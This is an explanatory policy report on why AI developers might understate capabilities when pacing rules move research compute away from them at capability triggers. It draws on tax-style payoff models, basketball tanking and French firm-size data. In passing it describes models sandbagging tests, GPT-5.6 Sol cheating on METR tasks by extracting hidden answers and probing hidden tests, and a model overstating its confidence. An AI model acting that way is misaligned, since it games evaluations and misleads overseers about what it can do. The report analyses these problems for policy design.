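# Incentives for AI Developers to Understate Capabilities When Resources Are Reallocated

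## How pacing rules would move resources as capability rises

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They rely on computing power, or compute, from very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Part of that compute goes to capabilities research, which aims to make the next model better. This research includes long training runs, smaller experiments that help researchers design them, and the generation of artificial data for models to learn from. Another part goes to running finished models for paying customers. This is called external inference, where inference means any running of a finished model. Research and customer service use much the same chips, so the time a chip spends serving customers brings in money but is not available for research.

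Research has needed more chips since models began to do some of it themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A model that plans and runs experiments also uses chips, and that use counts as research even though it is technically inference. If this trend goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

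In 2026 several groups proposed ways of pacing AI development, which means deliberately moderating how fast companies develop AI systems above a given capability level. Some of the proposals contain a reallocation rule, which moves resources, chiefly compute, from capabilities research to other uses. Such a rule may take effect or become stricter at a measured capability level, called the trigger. A developer that stands to lose research compute by showing what its model can do has a reason to show less. The strength of this incentive depends on the form of the rule and on who measures capability.

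### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

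In the open letter reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

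Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a general slowdown but each loses ground if it slows while the others continue. A rule that binds every company would solve that problem but create a smaller, similar one, since each company would do best if its rivals reported their capabilities fully while it understated its own.

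### Thresholds, then reallocation

The signatories did not specify what pacing would consist of. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found "pacing" too vague to judge as policy and proposed a conditional version.

Pacing rules would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them based on careful analysis. The rules would have no effect while activity stays below the thresholds. A company that exceeded one would face incentives to move resources out of the dangerous activity and into either "accelerating the diffusion of AI capabilities" or "accelerating R&D to make further AI research automation safer", in IFP's words. Diffusion means putting compute and talent into inference and new AI applications. IFP gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein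 structures. Safety R&D includes work on the models themselves and on what IFP calls societal resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

The scheme is appealing because the freed chips can still earn revenue or do a different kind of research. IFP stresses that progress under it could still be much faster than it is today. IFP does not think the current level of automation justifies reallocation, but it wants a plan for it now.

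That plan would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the US Department of Commerce. Its guidelines would contain the thresholds, the preferred split between capabilities research and safety work, and instructions for moving researchers and compute without ruining the companies commercially. Passing a threshold "would trigger consideration" of reallocation, so an official would still have to decide. IFP also lists as an open question whether the government should try to influence the allocation at all.

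A capability report enters this rule at the moment when someone compares a company's position with the threshold. IFP gives some thresholds purely as illustrations, and they differ a good deal in who could observe them:

- improvement from one model to the next faster than a set rate;
- an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption standard such as RSA or AES;
- an AI system that someone uses to design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set sum;
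- a result in a company's internal tests for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), or a series of incidents that causes a set amount of harm.

Outsiders would probably notice a run of harmful incidents, but they would learn about an internal test result only if the company told them. The company is also the first to see how fast its unreleased models are improving. IFP wants companies to publish much more of this information, including how they divide their compute and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It recommends against making this a legal duty, and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incident reports. It would also place CAISI staff inside the companies, which would let the government see some of this information directly.

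Whether capability growth appears to have sped up already depends on who measures it. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper line of capability growth, while independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A threshold on the rate of improvement might therefore have been passed on Anthropic's figures but not on Epoch's. In this case the company reported the faster growth, but no company stood to lose compute as a result.

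One of IFP's tests for a good policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A threshold that relies on voluntarily reported figures has trouble meeting that test, because the company that examines its models most thoroughly will tend to find a dangerous capability first and so be the first to face reallocation.

### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published its own answer, *How to pace the US frontier*, about a week after the letter. The paper starts from compute and sets out four options. The crudest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute for external inference. The group regards this as a stopgap.

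The second option lets capabilities research continue with a small share of a company's compute. The company must spend at least a minimum fraction of its compute, for example 70%, on serving outside customers, and another minimum fraction, for example 25%, on transparent safety research. It can also meet the second requirement by donating that compute to outside safety organisations. In this example, the remaining 5% can go to capabilities research, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.

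Auditors would check that the safety research is transparent, meaning that the company publishes the code and results of everything it runs on the safety share, with limited exceptions. They would not try to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most AI research mixes the two and a regulator would know far less about the work than the company does. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would fund the work itself and give the benefit to its competitors. The drawback is that a company may keep its best production code out of the safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which makes the research less relevant to real systems. For that reason, the proposal would start with a safety share of around 5%, let auditors approve redactions case by case, and raise the share once the arrangement produces safety results without much capability progress.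 Its modelling assumes that a 25% safety share would still yield as much capability progress as another 5% of compute, which doubles the effective research ration to 10%.

External inference also has a loophole. A company could sell compute to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with the model, and buy the data back. The proposed rules would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. Auditors with access similar to employees' would check that compute reported as external inference was actually used for it.

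So far the company has to report only how it uses its chips. But nobody knows in advance how much a given ration slows progress, so the AI Futures Project recommends that the government learn to measure frontier capabilities well and then use the measurements to adjust the minimum shares. The measure might be something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Ideally, some of the tests would be private so that companies cannot prepare for them.

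The government, or third parties permitted to test internal models, would measure capability. Auditors would also have to see evaluations of any internal model. Reading a company's own evaluation only lets an auditor check the company's report, whereas running a new test produces a separate report, though still on a model that the company supplies. The paper notes that a company that wanted to progress faster "without triggering harsher compute allocations" might make its AIs underperform in the tests, but suggests that auditors could probably detect this.

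### A fixed share and a share that tightens

The two proposals raise the same question of design, which is whether a company's ration depends on its score. Take an imaginary developer with 100,000 chips. Under a fixed rule it must always give 70% to customers and 25% to safety. Under a tightening rule it must give 50% and 5% while its measured capability is below the trigger, and 70% and 25% above it. (The lower pair of figures is invented for the example.)

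| Rule | Research chips, score below trigger | Research chips, score above trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that tightens | 45,000 | 5,000 |

With the fixed share, the developer gains no research chips by reporting a lower score. It might still be tempted to report research as customer service, but that is a chip-accounting problem. With the tightening share, the developer loses 40,000 chips, nearly nine-tenths of its research compute, if its score is one point too high. Because the whole loss happens at the trigger, a developer just above it has the most to gain from a slightly worse result, while one far below it has nothing to gain.

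A rule that fixes the share of resources to be reallocated, regardless of capability, is harder to game than one that depends on measuring it. But the AI Futures Project gives a good reason why regulators might not want a fixed share. A constant percentage adds most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the risk of going too fast is greater and more capable AIs can help with safety research.

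A fixed share also needs a starting point, which can in effect be a capability trigger. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the milestone it calls Automated Coder, the level at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up using AI. The group's members give median dates for this between 2027 and 2030. The milestone is defined by what a company would prefer, and the company itself is best placed to report that. The group worries that companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees they have reached this one.

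Their third option tracks progress without using a capability score. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. An auditor would need the date training ended and a way to tell which work counts as AI research. The writers also mention a variant that caps the capability score of such models, which would make the rule depend on capability reports again. Their fourth option, which they consider the best if regulators could run it well, replaces the capability score with outside assessors' estimates of each company's risk. Companies would still have the same motive to look less dangerous, and the writers expect them to press the assessors for lower estimates.

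### How a report can come out too low

A developer understates capability when it reports less than it has, or less than it has reason to believe it has. It can do this by making false statements or by testing weakly. Similarly, a shopkeeper whose tax rises with his takings can write a smaller figure on the form or show the inspector only the takings from the quietest day of the week.

Weak testing is possible because a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out all that the model can do. They can give it better prompts, more tools, more time or some extra training. A developer that does little of this can report low scores without falsifying any result.

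Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The developer may have trained the model to do this, or the model may do it without anyone's instruction, in which case the developer can report the low score in good faith.

A low score therefore does not by itself show that anyone meant to mislead. The testers may have been short of time.

### What is in force in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US law takes research compute away from a developer because its models have passed a capability threshold. The existing state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concern published safety frameworks, and the White House accord of September is voluntary. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled.

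That may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill on frontier developers, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Developers would have a duty to report, but that account mentions no loss of compute tied to the result. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain with a Republican president still in office.

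Companies have already faced restrictions because of capability findings. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on two Anthropic models. The restrictions applied to customer releases, not to research compute.

The companies' own proposals come closer to a trigger. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One would require embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access. The fifth ties the pace of development to progress on safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits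 unless protections improve to match. Amodei also recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

Anthropic has moved some resources voluntarily. InfoCom reports that dozens of its technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring work, and that more than 100 others will follow. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Neither step depends on a score, but a third measure depends on a judgement of capability. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at improving later ones,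 according to a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*. This restriction is short, but it works like a trigger, and if Anthropic itself decides which models qualify, it can avoid the restriction by giving a model a modest internal assessment.

OpenAI published its proposal on the same day, 30 November. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* explains that OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and that it favours perplexity as the main measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki concedes the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but they come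 from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The company has not said who would verify that a developer had stayed below a threshold.

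## When a low capability report pays

A developer whose model has passed the trigger loses research compute if it reports this. It can keep the compute by reporting a lower capability, but then it gives up whatever it could have earned by advertising the stronger model, and it risks being caught. Four quantities are enough for a first estimate of when the lower report is worth it.

### The payoff condition

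Let G be the developer's gain from keeping its research resources. G is the difference between what the chips are worth to the developer in research and what they would earn elsewhere. It is smaller than the full value of the chips, because the company would usually keep them after a reallocation and could still earn money with them.

Let R be the commercial benefit the developer loses by not claiming the higher capability. R may be large for a model on sale, since customers pay for capability. It is probably small for a model the company uses only internally, because no customers pay for it yet. R also shrinks if the developer can give the regulator one figure and its customers another.

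The other two quantities are the detection probability p, which is the chance that someone discovers the false or incomplete report, and the penalty F. Suppose that after a discovery the regulator also takes the research resources away, so that the developer loses G as well. Compared with an honest report, the low one then costs R in every case. With probability 1 − p it brings in G, and with probability p it costs F. Understating pays when

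(1 − p)G − pF > R,

or, solved for the detection probability, when

p < (G − R) / (G + F).

The numerator is the developer's profit from an undetected low report. The denominator is the developer's loss if it is caught, which is the research gain it forfeits plus the penalty.

Suppose that G is $2 billion and R is $0.5 billion (the dollar amounts here and in the examples below are invented). With a fine of $1 million, the cut-off is 1.5/2.001, or about 75%, so understating pays on average if the chance of discovery is below that. With a $6 billion penalty, the cut-off falls to 1.5/8, or about 19%. If the chance of discovery is 30%, understating gains the developer about $0.9 billion on average under the $1 million fine and costs it about $0.9 billion on average under the $6 billion penalty.

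The cut-off also depends heavily on R. With G still at $2 billion:

| Commercial benefit lost (R) | Cut-off with a $1 million fine | Cut-off with a $6 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 75% | 19% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 12.5% |
| $1.8 billion | 10% | 2.5% |

In the middle column, nearly all of the deterrent comes from losing G, so the figures would be almost the same with no fine. If R were above $2 billion, the developer would report its full capability even if nobody checked, and it might prefer to overstate it.

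The same condition gives the penalty a regulator would need, which better detection can greatly reduce. In the first row of the table, the regulator needs a penalty above $13 billion if the probability of detection is 10%, but only $1 billion if it is 50%.

The assumption that discovery removes all of G is optimistic. If an auditor finds the problem a year late, the developer has already run its experiments and may have trained its next model on the results. Suppose the regulator can recover only half of G. This matters most when penalties are small. With the $1 million fine, understating now pays even when discovery is certain, because the developer keeps $1 billion of research gain and gives up only about $0.5 billion. With the $6 billion penalty, the cut-off moves only from 19% to about 21%.

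### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that a developer knows its model's true capability and decides whether to hide it, but often the developer will not know. It can stop testing once the scores look comfortably low, and an investigator would then find only weak testing. Both p and F are probably lower for weak testing than for a false statement, so a developer can profit from weak testing even when it would not profit from lying.

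Uncertainty can also reduce the gain from avoiding a full test. If a developer sees only an even chance that the test would pass the trigger, its expected gain from avoiding the test is half of G, because the result might not have passed the trigger anyway.

A company that deceives a regulator risks its reputation as well as legal penalties. The regulator and some customers may be suspicious of its next report. The harm to the company depends on whether outsiders can tell deception from an honest mistake, which is hard when the low result came from a weak test.

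Many people inside a company see its test results, and more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed the July letter. Employees who object to a low report can leave or tell someone, so the company risks losing staff and being found out. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. Capability is probably harder to verify this way. A researcher who knows that a cluster of chips is running experiments can say so with confidence, but may mistake a decision to test lightly for the effect of an ordinary deadline.

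The condition also treats the developer as if it were alone, and ignores how rivals might react to the figure it publishes.

### Who rewards a low report

People who report on their own ability usually have a reason to exaggerate it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) work out when there is a reason to understate it instead. They model AI agents rather than companies. In their game, a user can do a task herself, with some effort and certain success, or delegate it to an agent for a fee. The agent privately knows whether it is likely or unlikely to succeed, and it reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, whatever the result. The user does not know how able or honest the agent is, and she sees its performance only if she delegates. The game has two rounds, so an agent that overstates its confidence and fails in the first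 may lose its fee in the second.

In this game, honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing). If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, and an agent that bluffed would lose nothing. Agents therefore usually overstate their confidence. An agent benefits from hiding confidence only when a low report gives it at least as good a chance of getting the task as a high one. This is never the case when the user delegates after high reports and refuses after low ones.

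The user would favour the low report only if she took low confidence as the better sign. This can happen only if she believes that strategic agents outnumber honest ones, because honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks. Changing the fee or the value of the task does not change this condition. Arghal and colleagues also gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of those it would probably complete.

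A reallocation rule is designed so that a low report benefits the developer, which is hard to achieve in the game. The regulator takes the low report at face value and leaves the developer more research compute. It doesn't have to infer the opposite of what the report says, and honest developers don't have to be a minority. Customers still prefer a high report, which is why R appears in the payoff condition, but the game has no second audience that prefers a low one.

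Two parts of the experiment's logic seem to apply to companies, although its figures do not. First, a regulator that expects honesty will tend to attribute a later discovery of higher capability to ordinary testing error, just as the trusting user attributes a failure to bad luck, so understating does less damage to the developer's reputation. Second, the user learns nothing about an agent that she turns away, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence. Similarly, a regulator that tested only models reported above the trigger would learn least about the models whose capabilities developers had understated.

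### One trigger or a sliding scale

The imaginary developer with 100,000 chips may use 45,000 of them for capabilities research below the trigger and 5,000 above it. If G is $2 billion, each of the 40,000 chips at stake is worth $50,000 more to the company in research than elsewhere. Suppose a sliding scale replaces the trigger, so that the research allowance falls from 45,000 chips to 5,000 over a band of 20 points, or by 2,000 chips for each point of measured capability. Suppose also that R grows by $25 million for each point that the developer doesn't claim.

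A developer that reports one point less than it has then faces quite different sums under the two rules:

| Rule | Research chips gained | Cut-off with a $1 million fine | Cut-off with a $6 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trigger, developer just above it | 40,000 | 99% | 25% |
| Sliding scale, developer inside the band | 2,000 | 74% | 1% |

Ordinary variation between test runs could account for a one-point understatement, so under either rule anyone who investigates is unlikely to prove that the developer meant to mislead. Under the trigger, that one point is worth $2 billion to the developer. On the sliding scale it is worth $100 million, and a developer that wanted the full $2 billion would have to understate by 20 points, which is much easier to notice.

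The sliding scale also has drawbacks. A developer 15 points below a single trigger gains nothing by understating, so a regulator can mostly trust its report. On a sliding scale, every developer inside the band gains a little from each point it conceals, so the regulator may receive figures that are all slightly too low. The scale also depends on a large penalty, as the table shows. With a $1 million fine, a one-point understatement is profitable at any detection probability below 74%, which is hardly better than under the trigger. A regulator that ignores small discrepancies, or reduces its penalties to match them, loses most of the scale's advantage.

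### Why a good result now can cost research later

So far the developer has faced a rule that it knows in advance. Regulators may also revise the rule as they learn, which the AI Futures Project recommends for its minimum shares of compute. A strong result could then lead to a tighter ration next year even if it exceeds no limit today.

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1980, and Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole in 1985. The standard example is a factory in a planned economy. If the factory beats this year's target, the planner raises next year's, so the manager has a reason to produce less than the factory could.

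Suppose that a regulator lets a company use 10,000 chips for research in the first year and wants the company's models to improve by about 5 points a year. The regulator doesn't know how much progress the company can get from a chip. An efficient company would gain 10 points with that allowance, and a less efficient one would gain 5. If the regulator sees 10 points, it concludes that half as many chips would be enough and cuts the allowance to 5,000 for the second year. If it sees 5 points, it keeps the allowance at 10,000.

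In the second and final year, nothing further depends on the result, so the company has no reason to hide it. In the first year, an efficient company that reports its 10 points loses 5,000 research chips the following year, or $250 million at the invented value of $50,000 a chip. It does better to report 5 points if that loss, discounted for delay and the risk of discovery, exceeds what the good result would have earned it immediately. With more than two years, the company faces the same choice in every year except the last.

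A regulator could remove the incentive by promising at the start not to change the allowance, whatever it sees. But it measures capability in order to act on the result, so once it has seen 10 points it will want to break the promise, and companies can foresee this. The 1985 paper deals with a planner that likewise cannot commit to next year's terms.

The ratchet also makes a modest result ambiguous. A report of 5 points may come from a less efficient company that told the truth or from an efficient one that understated its capabilities. If the regulator responds by cutting both companies' allowances, the honest company is penalized for the other's concealment.

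The factory manager actually produces less. An AI company can do that too, for instance by leaving a more efficient training method unused for a year. That would be wasteful, but it would slow development, which is the purpose of pacing. The rule fails when reported capability falls behind but actual capability does not. Evidence from other fields is therefore most useful where it distinguishes real underperformance from false reporting.

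### Basketball teams that gained by losing

In the National Basketball Association (NBA), teams choose new players in an annual draft, and the league has usually given the weakest teams the best chance of an early choice. Once a team can no longer reach the playoffs, losing does it little harm and may bring it a better player. The league has changed the draft rules several times while the game has stayed much the same, so researchers can compare how teams behave with and without the reward for losing.

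*Losing to win* (Taylor and Trogdon, 2002) compares three NBA seasons with different draft rules. The figures here come from a 1999 Baylor University release, *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, so the estimates in the published paper may differ somewhat. In 1983–84, a worse record brought a better draft pick. Teams eliminated from the playoffs were about two and a half times as likely to lose as playoff-bound teams, after adjusting for home advantage and the quality of both sides. For 1984–85, the league introduced a lottery that gave each of the seven non-playoff teams an equal chance of the first pick, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. By 1989–90, the league had weighted the lottery towards teams with worse records, and eliminated teams were again more than twice as likely to lose.

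The middle season makes the study persuasive. Eliminated teams might lose because they are discouraged or because they rest their best players, but both reasons would have applied equally in 1984–85. The economists had only one season under each rule, so they could not rule out every other difference between the years, and a statistically insignificant result does not prove that the effect had vanished. Still, the gap shrank when the league removed the reward and came back when the league restored it.

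The size of the prize matters too, as the payoff condition implies. *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* (2026), a paper on draft design, notes that when the new players are exceptionally good, a team may prefer to miss the playoffs to enter the lottery. In that case, G exceeds R.

Later reforms have tended to move the temptation elsewhere. Under a format that the league office was promoting in May 2026, seven of the weaker teams would each hold three lottery balls, so a team within that group would gain nothing by finishing lower (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Teams closer to the playoffs would hold two balls or one. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued that teams would aim to be mediocre instead of awful, because a middling club could be better off staying where it was. This repeats the problem of the single trigger, since effort makes no difference within a group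 but a small change in results at the boundary between groups is worth a lot.

Changing the date used to set draft positions has a similar effect. Scientific American describes a proposal by the researchers Munro and Banchio to base draft positions on the standings earlier in the season, before teams have given up on the playoffs. League officials fear that clubs would then lose on purpose from the start of the season. The women's league combines two seasons' records, so each deliberate loss helps a team less.

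The basketball example shows that organisations respond to a reward for poor results, and that the response can be large even when thousands of people are watching. It is not evidence about false reporting, since the defeats were real and everyone knew the score. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is weak testing, where the score is also genuine but is low because the developer put in too little effort. The comparison is limited because a club that loses on purpose has to live with its defeats, whereas a developer that tests its model badly still has the full model.

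### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law is a much closer parallel to a capability trigger. When a firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), create a health and safety committee and share profits with its workers, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied how firms behave near this threshold. It used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and based its main estimates on manufacturing.

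The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in the French tax data it rises to a peak at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. Firms also seemed to get stuck at 49, since 12% stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Garicano and colleagues built a model in which more talented managers run larger firms, and estimated that an extra cost above the threshold equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour would produce this pattern. They also estimated that the threshold holds back firms that would otherwise have had up to about 58 employees.

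They also estimated that the cost jumps by only about a fifth of one average worker's annual wage when a firm takes on its 50th employee. That is a rather small sum to hold back the growth of so many firms, so some of them may have found a cheaper way to stay at 49.

Employers report their own workforce size in the tax records. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated it from payroll records, which give the start and end date of each job. When they averaged the number of employees at the end of each quarter, as the tax form requires, the peak at 49 disappeared.

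The pattern of the errors is stronger evidence of deception than the mere disagreement between the two sets of figures, since either set could contain mistakes. Only 10% to 20% of firms declared the same number that the payroll records gave, even at sizes where they had nothing to gain. According to the accompanying working paper, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% around the threshold. Firms that left out exactly one employee became suddenly more common at a true size of 50, those that left out two at 51, and so on, with each error bringing the declared figure to 49. Traces of the pattern remained among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Noise in the payroll count should have produced matching jumps in errors in the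 other direction, but there were none.

Conditions strongly favored understating the headcount. Mistakes in the payroll records could bring heavy fines, but the headcount on the tax form does not normally affect the tax bill, so inspectors had no reason to check it and a false figure led to no fine. In the payoff condition, p and F were both close to zero, so even a small G was enough to make understating worthwhile.

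Declaring a false size also helped firms avoid having a works council. The legal duty to have one depends on a complicated count of full-time equivalents that outsiders cannot see, but unions and employees seem to have relied on the declared number, which was often public. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reached 50, and hardly changed when the reconstructed full-time-equivalent count reached 50. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that had understated their size grew about as fast afterwards as comparable firms that had not.

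Garicano and colleagues had thought misreporting was unlikely to be a major factor. They pointed to fines and prison sentences for employers who lie, and to 2,190 state inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. They also found signs that firms were actually adjusting. Just below the threshold, annual hours per worker were about 3.6% higher than expected and investment per worker also rose, as one would expect if firms were getting more work done without hiring.

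The point about penalties looks weak now, because the heavy penalties applied to other documents. The real adjustments are harder to dismiss, but a false headcount could produce something similar. If a firm with 51 workers declares 49, any per-worker figure calculated from the declared number rises by about 4%. The two groups also disagree about the payroll headcount for 31 December. Garicano and colleagues saw a fainter break at 50 and the later researchers saw none, though they studied different years. The cost estimate by Garicano and colleagues rests mainly on there being fewer firms at every size above 50, so a false peak at 49 would not invalidate it. The later work is more convincing about the peak itself. Much of what looked like firms refusing to grow was probably firms growing and underreporting their headcount.

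This difference determines whether a trigger works for pacing. A developer that really keeps its models below the trigger has done what the rule asks, but one that behaves like the French firms keeps developing at full speed while appearing to the regulator to have slowed down.

The comparison has limits because the French evidence comes from many thousands of mostly ordinary firms that attract little public attention, while there are only a few frontier developers and a false report from one of them would be a scandal. With so few companies, a regulator also could not look for a suspicious peak in reports just below the trigger. Developers would find it easier to misreport than the French firms in another respect. Employees are simple to count, and the payroll records already contained a second count that employers had good reason to get right. No routine record of this kind exists for what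 a model can do, so a regulator that doubted a developer's figure would have to arrange a new test.

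## What developers report today and which way they lean

Even a new test may not establish what a model can do. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. From one set of test runs, it calculated the same quantity as 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model would complete half the time. It gives the model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, and records how often the model completes each one. The length of a task is the time a person would need for it, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing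 this with how long the model can keep running.

Sol's cheating made the estimate difficult. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what hidden tests would check. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

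METR could treat the cheating runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Counting them as failures is reasonable because Sol did not do the task METR set. But a failure normally suggests that the model couldn't do the task, and here nobody knows whether it could. If Sol took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved honestly, 11.3 hours is too low.

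If METR counts the same runs as successes, it credits Sol with solving long tasks when Sol may only have found the answers. The resulting figure is also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, because even its longest tasks take a person about a day.

Discarding the runs leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon, so this compromise is less neutral than it looks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

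METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The two lower figures also depend on how well it detected cheating, because any cheating run it missed would count as an honest success. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have got different figures even if it scored cheating the same way.

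METR based its view of Sol on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It also believed that Sol fell short of "Critical" for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities.

Suppose a reallocation rule had a hypothetical trigger at 50 hours. OpenAI could report 11.3 hours, describe the method accurately and stay below the trigger. Discarding the cheating runs would put it above the trigger. METR had no research compute at stake and already had a standard method, but a developer with compute at stake could calculate all three figures and then find good reasons to report the lowest. Because it would have made no false statement, both the chance of detection and the penalty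 in the payoff condition would be close to zero.

A regulator could prevent this choice by fixing the scoring method in advance, but developers would still have others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on one maths test to 42% on another. A company can defend scoring its model on every question or only on the valid ones.

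### How much of its research Anthropic hands to Claude

The proposals for pacing focus mainly on AI systems that do AI research, so a trigger is more likely to depend on research automation than on a general score. Companies already have thresholds for research automation in their safety policies, and the wording leaves a lot to judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement applies to a model whose help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Anthropic's threshold refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

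On 17 September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

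By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic also calculated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The company could therefore cite an accurate figure in support of describing its research as almost entirely automated, about a quarter automated or not automated at all.

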